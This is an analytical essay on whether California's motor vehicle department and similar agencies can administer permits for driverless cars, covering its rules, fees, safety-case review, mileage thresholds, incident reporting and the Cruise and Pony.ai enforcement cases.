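# Can motor vehicle departments and similar agencies administer permits for advanced technology?

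## What a technology permit requires of the agency that issues it

A permit is an agency's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. For driving licences, pilots' certificates and taxi authorizations, someone applies, an official decides, and the agency can later withdraw the permit. Over the past fifteen years, American legislatures have extended permits to driverless cars, and some gave the work to the state motor vehicle department, an office with little experience of judging software. Whether such an agency can do the job matters outside transport too, because proposals to license frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose ones) and their developers assume an agency able to administer the licences.

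Before automated vehicles, motor vehicle departments tested and licensed drivers, registered vehicles, recorded who owned them and checked for insurance. This work was mostly record-keeping and involved a large number of small decisions. California's department had more than 170 field offices and almost 32 million registered vehicles in 2013. Public utilities commissions regulated the prices and service of power and water companies. Some also licensed businesses that carry passengers for hire, and reviewed their insurance and fares.

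Google, which was developing a self-driving car, urged states to clarify their laws and write rules for automated vehicles, according to Nowakowski and Shladover (2014), in *Answering the Challenges of Regulating Automated Vehicle Testing and Development in California*. Nevada passed the first such law in June 2011. California followed in September 2012, and Florida, Michigan and the District of Columbia acted by the end of 2013. Motor vehicle departments presumably seemed suited to the work because they already licensed drivers and registered cars. But Nowakowski and Shladover, whose Berkeley research group advised the California department, wrote that it had "no history of working on technology-intensive issues". It now had to regulate some of the most complicated systems in the world, they wrote, in a field that had long been a federal responsibility, with no technical standards to refer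 to and a little over two years to finish.

### Who governs the vehicle and who governs the driver

American law regulates cars separately from their drivers. Under a 1966 statute, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for the design and performance of vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet these standards, and NHTSA accepts this self-certification without testing or approving the cars before sale. *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety* (D'Agostino, Michael and colleagues, 2024) explains that there is no federal road-safety permit. Some of the more than 70 standards involve crash tests at independent sites; for others, a manufacturer attests to compliance or sends photographs. Once cars are on the market, NHTSA can test them, open an investigation, and impose a recall if it determines that a vehicle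 breaks a standard or poses an unreasonable risk.

States regulate drivers, registration, insurance and the rules of the road. California still describes its role this way. In June 2026, Bernard Soriano of the state's motor vehicle department told legislators that manufacturers self-certify to the federal standards while states oversee licensing, registration, insurance and operational safety (hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Transportation*, 2026).

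Federal law governs vehicle equipment, and states license drivers. This division worked as long as the driver was a person. *Regulatory challenges for road vehicle automation* (Shladover and Nowakowski, 2019) explains that automation moves the watching, deciding and steering from the driver to the vehicle. The software that does the driving is then both vehicle equipment and the driver. A state that wants to keep bad drivers off the road has to evaluate the software, but if it starts testing the software's design, it is doing work that falls under federal authority, and it has no federal standard to test against.

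Federal standards do not cover how well an automated vehicle drives, so a company can truthfully certify compliance with every applicable standard without showing whether its car will stop for a school bus. In July 2026, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison described plans to test how automated vehicles behave, in a Bloomberg story published by Claims Journal as *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency's first step was to ask for comments. In September, the US Department of Transportation promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, acknowledging that none existed. Fischer (2026) points out in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the strategy is nonbinding guidance.

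Congress may limit states' authority over automated vehicles. In February 2026 a House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would set safety standards and override state laws on automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). In May a House committee approved a bill on commercial vehicles that could also override some state and local rules, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. In a letter that the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) quoted at the end of July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy was still asking for authority to prevent "a patchwork of State laws."

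States have waited a long time for federal answers about the safety of automated vehicles. A writer at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2014) thought it understandable that any motor vehicle department would avoid the safety questions in the hope that NHTSA would eventually answer them. Ten years later, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators' *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) still described the dilemma of states approving tests on public roads with no assurance that the vehicles met a minimum federal safety standard.

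### The five tasks of a permit system

Any permit system requires the agency to do five things: set a standard, judge applications, monitor permit holders, investigate incidents, and impose sanctions. These tasks require different staff and powers, so an agency can do one well but be unable to do another.

A standard establishes what applicants must show and gives the agency grounds to refuse those who don't show it. Morrison wants tests that let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes, and NHTSA, in its regulatory agenda entry on the Office of Management and Budget site, calls for tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". Writing such tests requires engineers who know how these systems fail, lawyers who can take a rule through public comment, and several years of research funding.

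Nowakowski and Shladover show how a state can lack the standards, tests and information that a permit requires. They separated competency, meaning how well the automation copes with the road, from functional safety, meaning how well it copes with its own faults. An international standard for functional safety existed, but it was written for vehicles with a human driver as the backup. There were no tests of competency, and developing them was far beyond the project's scope and the department's timetable. The most California could do was list some minimum behaviours and verify that manufacturers had tested for them, which the two researchers called necessary but by no means sufficient. Companies also did not want to disclose future products or business plans, so the department had to write deployment rules without knowing what the vehicles would be like.

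Part of judging an application is ordinary departmental work. AAMVA recommends that a company seeking to test on public roads supply vehicle identification numbers, a list of its test drivers, evidence that it can pay for injuries and damage, and a record of the places that have granted or refused it a permit. A clerk can check all of that. The application should also contain a safety plan and the company's own certification that it has already tested the technology in controlled conditions resembling the roads it will use. A clerk can confirm that these documents are included, but evaluating them takes technical capacity, which is an agency's ability, through its own staff or experts it can call on, to judge whether a company's evidence supports its claims.

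A permit demands more of the agency when the applicant submits a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. California has required one since April 2026. D'Agostino and colleagues note that a safety case can run to hundreds or thousands of pages, and that in the nuclear and maritime industries independent bodies evaluate it and advise the decision-maker. Reviewers need experience with comparable systems and access to the underlying test results, so the agency must pay for specialist staff or contractors. AAMVA, whose expectations are more modest, advises each motor vehicle agency to name a lead person for automated vehicles, who "may eventually become dedicated to the project", and warns that this post may need funding. One such person could manage the files but would struggle to find a flaw in a thousand-page engineering argument.

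Monitoring is harder for software than for most things that agencies license, because the product changes after approval. A company can send new code to its whole fleet overnight. AAMVA recommends that testers obtain authorization before making changes that affect the information in their permit, but this helps only if someone at the agency can tell a trivial update from an important one. Monitoring also depends on what information the agency can legally demand from the company and what it obtains in practice. Because crashes are rare, useful reports also cover hard braking, stalled vehicles and system failures. They need to include mileage as well, since the counts mean little without it. An agency therefore needs a legal requirement that companies report, a database for the reports, and analysts who review them.

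Until the 2026 regulations, a gap in California's rules meant that the motor vehicle department stopped collecting crash reports once a company moved from a testing permit to a deployment permit, which allows it to serve the public. Reports from the testing stage covered 983 collisions over twelve years, and Soriano said at the hearing, which CalMatters transcribed, that it was "still too early to definitively say" whether the cars were safer than human drivers.

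When something goes wrong, the agency has to establish what happened and why. A police report records positions and damage, but the evidence of the cause is in sensor logs, software versions, video and records of what remote staff did, and the company holds nearly all of it. AAMVA concedes that recovering incident data without the manufacturer's involvement may be difficult. Elise Sanguinetti, a plaintiffs' lawyer and therefore an interested party, told California legislators that getting such evidence takes years of litigation even after a death. A permit agency may not have the subpoena power that she can use in those cases.

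An investigating agency needs the power to demand original records by a deadline, and at least one person who can read them and notice what is missing. It also needs money it can spend at short notice, since an office may go a year without a serious case and then face one that occupies its whole staff. It must also check that the repair worked. D'Agostino and colleagues argue that federal regulators can be certain a software recall worked only by waiting to see whether the fault reappears in crash data. An agency with its own simulation or test facilities would depend less on waiting.

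Imposing a sanction requires lawyers more than engineers. AAMVA advises states to give themselves the power to fine a company, suspend or revoke its permit, or refuse renewal, on grounds that include false information in the application, late reports and breaches of traffic law. It also advises an appeal process, so the agency needs a record that will hold up on appeal and a legal budget to defend its decision against a company that may have far more to spend. Intermediate penalties help because an agency that can only revoke a permit will often take no action. California's 2026 rules let the department restrict a company's fleet size, operating area, hours or types of road instead.

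The sanction is also weaker without a clear standard. At the June hearing the committee chair, Lori Wilson, asked whether the department had an objective standard for acting on the notices that police can now issue when an automated vehicle breaks traffic law. Miguel Acosta of the department replied that every circumstance would differ and that it would look at all the facts, including how the manufacturer proposed to fix the problem. That may be the only honest answer a state agency can give, but a company can dispute such a judgement more easily than a failed test.

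### Registration, self-certification and substantive review

Permits differ in how much the agency checks before issuing them. In a registration, the agency records who is doing what. To register a family car, for example, the owner supplies a name, a vehicle identification number, proof of insurance and a fee. If the papers are complete, the agency issues a number plate without evaluating the car.

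Under self-certification, a company also takes legal responsibility for a statement about quality. For example, a manufacturer certifies that a new vehicle model meets the federal safety standards, and the government can punish it later if that statement is false. Self-certification costs the agency little at the start, but the protection depends almost entirely on how well the agency monitors and investigates.

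Substantive review means an official examines the evidence and can refuse the application. The driving test is a small example. An examiner sits in the car and watches the applicant turn, change speed and park, and some applicants fail. Motor vehicle departments have run these tests for generations, with trained examiners and a set course.

An automated-vehicle permit can combine all of these, and it is hard to tell which from its name. California's department first explored having third parties verify the technology, according to AAMVA, and then shifted to self-certification. D'Agostino and colleagues described the application in 2024 as a simple form in which developers made a series of attestations and attached appendices as evidence. Whether that amounts to substantive review depends on what an official does with the appendices. Colorado tried an intermediate approach, in which its state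 patrol checked the lights, steering and brakes of test vehicles and watched them hold their lane and react to objects in their path, but did not examine the software.

Some people have proposed a driving test for the software, arguing that a machine should face what every new driver faces. AAMVA objects that nobody has settled what to test, how, or who would do it, and that passing a fixed set of manoeuvres does not assure safe driving in changing conditions. The second objection also applies to new human drivers, but it is stronger for software. An examiner who watches a person drive for twenty minutes can assume the person knows many things that most people know, such as what a child chasing a ball is likely to do, while software that completes the same course may have none of that knowledge.

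AAMVA therefore recommends that states not approve automated driving systems or give them a skills test for now, partly because states would have to employ experts in the field to do so. It adds that a state certificate could create a false sense of security and expose the state to liability. Until the federal government does more, AAMVA recommends that companies certify their own systems, as they do for other vehicle equipment. A state that follows this advice spends very little on review, but it accepts a company's word about how its software drives, without a federal driving standard for the software to meet.

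## California's motor vehicle department: permits, staff and data

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has issued permits for automated driving systems in stages since 2014, despite the advice to leave them unapproved. Under rules that took effect in April 2026, its staff must review a company's safety argument before the company can test or deploy its cars. AAMVA objected to this kind of review because states would have to employ experts. Information about what California requires companies to file is much easier to find than information about who reads the filings.

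### From the 2012 law to the 2026 rules

The 2012 law, Senate Bill 1298, gave the department until January 1, 2015 to write rules for the testing and general use of automated vehicles. Legislators wanted safe testing, but they also wrote that the state "seeks to avoid interrupting these activities", according to *The California Department of Motor Vehicles*, a chapter from about 2014 on the department's first rules. The department took this to mean that it should protect the public without hindering tests on public roads.

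The law required manufacturers to certify, before general use, that their automated technology met federal safety standards, but no federal standards for that technology existed. A strict reading would have kept automated vehicles in testing indefinitely. The department decided it would have to rely on whatever standards state law supplied.

California's motor vehicle department began with testing, the easier half of the job. Its 2014 rules required a person in the driver's seat who could take control at any time, and testers had to log when and why the automation shut off, as Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reported. Companies also had to list their cars and test drivers, describe how they trained those drivers, report crashes, and show that they could pay $5 million in damages. Apart from the logs, these requirements were similar to those the department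 already had for licensing driving schools.

Rules that took effect in April 2018 let companies test vehicles with nobody in the driver's seat and then deploy them, and a 2019 amendment added light delivery vehicles. Companies did not have to complete a set mileage before moving from one permit to the next. The department wrote these rules before it had seen a robotaxi in service, and they stayed in force for eight years with little change. It held workshops on replacing them in 2023, published a draft in August 2024 and finished the new rules in April 2026. Under the old rules, robotaxis went from experiment to ordinary business. By September 2025 Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, was making more than a million passenger trips a month in the state, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April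 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for the June hearing.

### What applicants file and what staff do with it

Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the 2026 testing rules, a company starts with a permit to test with a driver. It pays $3,600 for two years, which covers ten vehicles and twenty test drivers, and supplies each car's identification number, licence plate and software version. It certifies that every test driver has held a licence for three years, has no more than one point on it and has had no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. It also outlines its training course and proves that it has the $5 million. A clerk could check nearly all of these requirements. The exception is the description of the company's safety case, which every application must include under a requirement new in 2026.

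The second permit allows testing with an empty driver's seat. The company must first complete 50,000 miles with a test driver, spread across the operational design domain. This domain is the set of places, roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the system is built to drive itself. Heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles, up to 400,000 of them in other states. The application includes the past year's crashes, system failures and hard braking, and a plan for how police and firefighters should handle the car. The company must also show that it has notified local authorities, and describe how the car will bring itself to a safe stop if the system fails.

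The third permit is for deployment, which the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for that stage defines as operation outside a testing programme. A company needs this permit to charge for rides. The mileage requirement applies again, this time to driverless testing, according to the department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department must also give public notice before it issues the permit.

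Staff have ten business days to tell an applicant for a testing permit whether all the documents have arrived. They then carry out a "substantive review", for which the rules set no deadline, and approve the application if it is "sufficient". Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, points out that the department decides what counts as sufficient. The highway patrol reviews and approves the plans for police and firefighters, so people with direct experience of the problem see at least that part of the application.

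A company that wants to change its driverless testing files a modification. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, the explanation the department filed with the proposed rules, separates basic updates, such as a new address or extra vehicles, from changes that need a substantive review, such as a new operating area or a new vehicle platform. The fee is $70 for either kind. A new version of the driving software is not on the list of changes that require a modification. The company gives the version number on its application, which helps the department trace a fault to a version, but the company can apparently replace the software that staff reviewed without another review.

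### Who reads the applications

The 2012 law allowed the department to consult outside experts as it wrote its rules, and it did so from the beginning. It hired PATH, the Berkeley research group to which Nowakowski and Shladover belonged, to advise on testing, performance and safety standards. It set up a steering committee with the highway patrol, NHTSA and the state's insurance and transportation departments. It also spent time with the companies, which taught it about the "capabilities, differences, and more importantly, limitations of the technology", according to *The California Department of Motor Vehicles*. The department had no history in the field, so it could hardly have avoided learning from the companies it would regulate, but it needed PATH to check what they told it.

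Advice on how to write a rule does not help much with an individual application. PATH could explain what a good test would measure, but department staff still had to review each company's file and decide whether it was good enough. This was a modest job when the files consisted mostly of certifications, but it is much bigger now.

The department's Autonomous Vehicles Branch runs the permit programme. Its chief, Miguel Acosta, joined in August 2018, a few months after the driverless rules took effect. A biography published by the Transportation Research Board (2023) lists earlier posts in registration operations, field offices and government liaison. That is a reasonable background for running a permit programme, but it means that other staff or contractors have to judge the technical evidence. No public document appears to give the branch's headcount, other job titles or annual budget. The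 State of California's *2024-25 Governor's Budget* breaks the department's spending down by broad programmes such as vehicle identification and compliance.

The closest available figure is in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 33 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025), which analyses the cost of a bill to ban driverless deliveries and have the department study the technology. The department estimated that the bill would cost about $1.23 million a year for five years: $500,000 for outside technical experts to evaluate how the vehicles performed, $250,000 for a contractor to manage the project, and $475,000 for the department's own staff to oversee the contracts, coordinate with other agencies and complete the analysis. The department therefore planned to contract out most of the technical work. It based the estimate on its existing consulting contracts for automated vehicle deployment, which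 suggests that contractors were helping it before the safety case requirement was introduced.

In its cost analysis of a 2026 bill on remote staff and emergency procedures, the California Legislature estimated that the department would have a one-time cost of about $115,000 for writing regulations. The highway patrol expected to need 61 new staff, at about $17 million a year. The bill may have given the department very little work, or the department may have expected to do the work with existing staff.

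The Motor Vehicle Account, the main source of funds for both the department and the highway patrol, was on course to exhaust its reserves in 2025–26 and fall about $140 million short. Legislators covered the gap with transfers from two air pollution funds. In the budget summary that spring, the governor committed to "limiting new workload or initiatives", but within a year the department had taken on the review of safety cases.

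### What the fees would buy

Comparing permit fees with the cost of an engineer requires knowing how many permits there are, and the official sources disagree. According to the CalMatters transcript, Soriano of the DMV told the June 2026 hearing that 27 companies held permits to test with a driver, six to test without one, and three to deploy. The California Assembly Transportation Committee wrote in its paper for the same hearing that 36 companies held permits to test with a driver.

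The lower number is more likely to be right because it comes from the agency that issues the permits and fits the department's count of 30 in July 2025, after years of decline. The committee's paper is also unreliable on similar points. It gives the earlier peak as 58, although McLellan (2019), in *The California DMV on Autonomous Cars*, reported a talk in which Acosta counted 64 active permits. It reports only two department actions against manufacturers since testing began, whereas Acosta testified to three revocations and 14 suspensions.

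The counts of 27 and six add up to 33 testing permits. Each costs $3,600 for two years, so they bring in $118,800 every two years, or $59,400 a year. Companies also pay $50 for each further batch of vehicles and drivers, which would add several thousand dollars at the 2019 numbers (840 vehicles and 2,725 drivers). These figures exclude fees for the three deployment permits. A senior transportation engineer at the state's transportation commission cost $158,736 in salary alone in 2024–25, according to the California Department of Finance (2024). The testing fees would cover a little over a third of that salary, or about two-fifths using the committee's count of 36.

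In 2014 the fee was even lower, at about $150 per application, so fifty applications would have raised about $7,500. That is less than a month's salary for a supervising transportation engineer, who earned more than $10,000 a month according to the California Department of Finance's salary tables from the following years.

At the senior engineer's salary, the $3,600 fee pays for about 47 hours of work, which must cover the application review and two years of monitoring. The $70 fee for reviewing a modification, such as a new operating area, pays for about 55 minutes. The Motor Vehicle Account covers the shortfall. California could charge much more. A $100,000 fee would mean little to a company with a large robotaxi fleet but might deter a small one that wants to test three cars, so the state could scale the fee to fleet size.

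### Judging a safety case

A safety case requires a company to argue that its cars are safe, so a reviewer can ask whether the conclusion follows instead of only checking that the right person signed a certification. If the company says that its cars can cope with fog, for example, the reviewer can ask how thick the fog was in the tests, how often the sensors lost track of a pedestrian, and what the car did next. The 2026 rules require the company to cover testing, remote assistance, cybersecurity, incident investigation and about ten other subjects, and to explain why if it leaves any out.

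However, the department receives a description of the safety case. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed the draft after comments so that companies describe how their evidence supports the argument but do not have to hand over all of it, since the evidence "may be highly technical and voluminous". Companies need to describe only the non-proprietary aspects of the system's design. A good reviewer can find a missing step in such a description, but would have trouble noticing that a test result was weaker than the summary suggested. For driverless testing, the department can request any further information it considers necessary, so it could ask for the results themselves, but it would need someone who knew which ones to ask for.

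There is no agreed standard for judging a safety case. The department acknowledges that there are several recognised approaches and leaves companies to say which ones they used. One is UL 4600, a private standard. According to D'Agostino and colleagues, it suggests hundreds of possible faults and hazards, along with ways to evaluate them. Some commenters complained that California's definition of a safety case was broader than UL 4600's, but the department kept it.

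The people best able to judge these documents are engineers who have written them for similar systems, and many of those presumably work or consult for the applicants. Under the rules, the department's review "may involve consultation with third-party experts". According to Inside Global Tech, when companies worried about their secrets, the department replied that its contracts would bind the experts to confidentiality. This is looser than the nuclear and maritime practice of having an independent body evaluate each case, because the department can choose not to consult an expert. The $500,000 a year in its 2025 estimate was for a study of the technology, not for reviewing permits.

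### What 50,000 miles can show

The mileage thresholds look more objective than the safety case, but they prove less than one might expect. Suppose that a company completes its 50,000 miles without a single crash that injures someone. If injury crashes happen independently and at a steady rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean record at the usual 95% confidence level, one sets that chance to 5%:

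e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

For 50,000 miles this gives 3/50,000, or 60 injury crashes per million miles.

Human drivers do far better than the bound from 50,000 clean miles. Police-reported crashes in the United States injured an estimated 2,217,000 people in 2011, according to *The California Department of Motor Vehicles*. Americans drove roughly three trillion miles that year, so the rate was about 0.74 injuries per million miles. This benchmark is rough because it counts injured people rather than crashes, which makes human drivers look worse, and leaves out unreported crashes, which makes them look better. But the bound is about 80 times higher, and no plausible correction would close that gap.

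A dangerous system would usually pass. A car that injured people at ten times the human rate would still have about a 69% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without injuring anyone.

The 500,000 miles required of trucks are better at screening out dangerous systems. Driving that distance without an injury crash gives an upper bound of 6 injury crashes per million miles, about eight times the human figure. A system ten times as dangerous as a human driver would have only a 2% chance of doing so, but one three times as dangerous would have about a one in three chance. The human figure also covers all vehicles, and crashes involving heavy trucks tend to do more damage. A company would need about four million miles without an injury to show, with the same confidence, that its system injures people no more often than human drivers do.

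These calculations favor the applicant because a test driver sits in the car for all the miles required for the first driverless permit. The driver takes over when the car is about to make a mistake, so a clean record partly reflects the driver's performance. The rule also sets no maximum number of crashes. A company must complete the miles and report what happened, and the department then decides whether the risk is unreasonable.

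I would not conclude from this that the thresholds are useless.

Testing permits keep out companies that are not ready, and they let staff read about some failures and near misses before a company runs cars without a test driver. But showing that a system is as safe as a human driver takes millions of miles of driving, and a company drives most of those miles after deployment.

### The gap after deployment

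Under the 2018 rules, companies had to file crash reports and disengagement reports for testing but not for deployment. A disengagement is a moment when the automated system shuts off or the test driver takes over because of a failure or a safety concern. Companies with testing permits drove a little over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers.

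The reporting gap was smaller for crashes than for other events. The California Assembly Transportation Committee notes that companies kept sending the department crash data voluntarily, and that federal rules required crash reports regardless of a company's state permit. But companies may stop reporting voluntarily when the reports matter most. Sanguinetti, who spoke for the consumer attorneys at the hearing, pointed out that Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, did not have to report its October 2023 collision with a pedestrian to the department because it was operating under a deployment permit.

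A cautious test driver who took over early made a company's disengagement reports look worse, and a company could improve its figures by testing on easy roads. The department warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". It dropped them in 2026 because, according to its statement of reasons, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

In their place, companies report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction has stopped the system from driving reliably. This removes a lot of noise but gives companies more discretion over what to report. If the software is working as designed but misjudges a cyclist's path, and the driver brakes in time, the company might decide there was no malfunction and leave out an event that the old reports would have included.

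No one was required to report stalled cars to the department. According to the committee, it learned of them from news reports and social media. This weakness became obvious on December 20, 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put traffic signals out of action. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive in person to demand that the cars leave the streets. However, a highway patrol crew that came across one stopped car got it out of the way in about two minutes. Waymo has since updated its software to handle dark signals better.

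Legislators had tried to close the reporting gap before the blackout. AB 3061, a 2024 bill by Assemblymember Matt Haney, would have required reports of collisions, traffic violations, disengagements and other incidents involving autonomous vehicles on public roads. Consumer attorneys, the Teamsters union and the Consumer Federation of California sponsored it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the department later required much of the same reporting through its own rules.

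### What companies now report

The 2026 rules require crash reports under every type of permit, in the federal format, which California will keep even if the federal government abandons it. Companies also report their mileage, system failures and immobilizations, monthly during testing and quarterly after deployment. During testing they must also report hard braking, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) at more than half the acceleration of gravity, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. In comments submitted by the SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, the city's transport, police and fire agencies supported crash and immobilization reports after deployment.

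Companies had 120 days, until late August 2026, to begin reporting system failures and immobilizations in testing. They must describe the cause of each failure so that "a non-technical person can understand" it. This helps the public, and the department may also expect many of the reports' readers to lack technical training. Staff can also demand sensor data and video from the 30 seconds before a crash or a failure.

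It is unclear whether the new reports would have captured the blackout. An immobilization counts only if the car is stopped in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes at a dark signal and then carries on, perhaps after advice from a remote assistant, does not seem to qualify. The committee says that Waymo's cars ultimately completed their trips, so many of the 1,593 stops could have gone unreported. Wilson, the committee chair, raised this at the hearing with Renée Gibson of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, who said that it depended on the regulator's interpretation and offered to send a better answer later. The department could settle the matter by requiring reports of any stop of more than two minutes in a traffic lane.

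Other problems do not fit the categories either. San Francisco firefighters answered 284 emergency calls in 2025 for passengers who had fallen asleep in automated cars and whom remote staff could not wake. Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief, told the hearing that the passenger woke up and left in 277 of these cases. The calls kept crews out of service for 113 hours. The motor vehicle department would have to get that figure from the city, because the new reports do not cover it.

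Manufacturers must also send the department any notice of noncompliance that police issue for a traffic violation. They have 72 hours to do so, or 24 if the officer marks the notice as a priority. The industry association gave July 2026 as the start date. A notice carries no fixed penalty. The committee worried that the police did not have to send the department a copy, which would leave it relying on manufacturers to report their own violations. Acosta testified that the rules require both the police and the manufacturer to send the notice.

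### The strictest rules in the country

Soriano told legislators that California's framework was "among the most rigorous, structured, and transparent" in the United States, and that no other state takes companies through formal stages from testing to deployment. Acosta added that the department had worked with cities and manufacturers on stalled cars before it had any right to the data, and that what it learned shaped the new rules.

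The industry largely agrees. Gibson said that the department adopted the country's most stringent rules over a decade ago and had now made them stricter. No other state has mileage thresholds, she said, and other states and the federal government require only collision reports. The association has an interest in telling legislators that its members are already tightly regulated, but the comparison seems fair, if limited. AAMVA advises the states in that comparison not to approve the technology at all, so California could have the strictest rules and still lack the staff to examine the data it collects.

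Sanguinetti welcomed the new reports, which she said had a lot in common with AB 3061. She mainly criticized the rules for not guaranteeing public access to the reports. If the department keeps the information private, she said, injured people will face the same long court battles to get it from the companies. Gibson did not see this as a gap, since lawsuits would still need their own investigations. Wilson noted that the department had made its earlier, more limited data public, supported doing the same with the new data, and promised to ask.

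The California Legislature's analysis of the 2026 bill on remote staff found that the department could post summary statistics from operators on its website at a minor cost that it could absorb. Those totals would help a researcher compare companies, but before someone could get the video of a particular crash, the state would have to decide how much of a company's file the public can see.

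## Suspending Cruise in 2023 and restricting Waymo in 2026

Until April 2026, California's motor vehicle department could formally penalize a company whose automated cars had become dangerous only by suspending or revoking its permit. Either decision could be right even if nobody at the department knew what was wrong with the software, as happened with Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer.

In October 2021 one of Pony.ai's test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont, and the department quickly suspended the company's permit. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, investigated the software. Computers round many numbers, so two calculations of the same position can differ by a trivial amount. According to an account of the federal findings quoted by the California Assembly Transportation Committee, one of Pony.ai's diagnostic checks could mistake such a difference for a sign that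 the car was in the wrong place. The driving system shut down, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds.

Pony.ai had corrected the code straight after the crash, so its engineers presumably found the fault first. NHTSA accepted the correction and let the three recalled cars return to the road. The department restored the permit by late 2022 but required a safety driver. It could stop the tests without understanding rounding errors. Deciding when they could resume took technical judgement, but the department could draw on NHTSA's work.

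### Cruise's fleet cut and the October crash

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was a harder case because its cars caused many small problems before they caused a serious one. In August 2023 the state's utilities commission allowed it to sell rides around the clock. Over the following days its cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. A suspension would have taken every driverless Cruise car off the road, which the department apparently thought too severe for the problems so far. It instead negotiated with Cruise, which agreed to halve its fleet.

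Halving Cruise's fleet was a sensible improvisation. Half as many cars should cause about half as many blockages, although each remaining car is as likely as before to stop in front of a fire engine. Cruise also had to agree to the cut. It presumably did so because the department could suspend its permit, and such an agreement works only while the company believes the department might do that.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman at Fifth and Market streets in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard and stopped with her underneath. Its software had detected a collision, and the car then dragged her 20 feet in what KQED reported was an attempt to pull over.

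Pulling over is usually the right response to a minor collision, but not when someone is under the car. A regulator therefore could not judge the software without knowing what the car did after its first stop.

### Two accounts of the video

Cruise staff met the California DMV and the highway patrol the next day and showed them footage from the car's cameras. The department wrote in its order suspending the driverless testing permit that this footage ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose any later movement. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency, which it did not name. It then asked Cruise for the rest of the video and received it on October 13.

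On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended both Cruise's driverless testing permit and its deployment permit. One ground was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In the deployment order, the department wrote that Cruise's omission "hinders the ability of the department to effectively and timely evaluate" the cars' safety. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) added that there was "no set time for a suspension".

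Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to establish what had happened and filed the firm's report with the utilities commission the following January (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers gave a different account of the October 3 meetings. Cruise employees had debated how much of the video to play and decided to play all of it, since stopping early might get them "accused of hiding the ball", as one wrote in an internal message quoted in Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). But the company streamed the video over a poor internet connection, and it froze and blacked out. According to Gizmodo, the employees had hoped the footage would "speak for itself" and stayed silent when this happened. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise at first believed California regulators had seen the dragging and later found out that they had not.

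The lawyers concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, but they called the suspension the result of a self-inflicted wound. In a passage quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, they wrote that Cruise staff "did not verbally point out these facts" in the meetings and went on sharing incomplete information afterwards. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports their explanation that senior people were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed the Cruise car, rather than the human driver, for causing the crash.

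In both accounts, nobody from Cruise told the department in plain words that the car had dragged a woman along the street. The accounts differ on whether Cruise tried to show the dragging on video. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise, and a finding that intent was unproven helped a company under federal investigation. But the firm's lawyers had read internal messages that the department had probably never seen, and much of what they wrote embarrassed their client. I find the bad connection believable, but it does not excuse Cruise's silence, because an employee who knew what the video showed could have described it in one sentence.

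Under either account, Cruise held the video, so the department's knowledge of the crash depended on what the company chose to play and what the connection could transmit. At the time, a deployment permit did not require Cruise to report the crash to the department. The department received the full footage ten days after the meeting and suspended Cruise's permits eleven days after that. The permits therefore remained valid for 22 days after the crash, and might have stayed valid longer without a tip from another agency.

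The technical explanation also came from the company's side, since Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the root cause. A state agency with its own crash engineers could have checked Exponent's work, but avoiding the original mistake would not have required engineers. Investigators normally ask for the original file instead of relying on a presentation. They would also compare the place where the car hit the woman with the place where it finally stopped, and a gap of 20 feet would have led them to ask what happened in between.

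Cruise never regained permission to drive without a person at the wheel, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in late 2024.

### Two enforcement actions or seventeen

In June 2026, legislators received two different counts of how often the department had used its powers. Committee staff counted two actions in their background paper, while Miguel Acosta of the department testified to three revocations and 14 suspensions since 2014, according to the CalMatters transcript.

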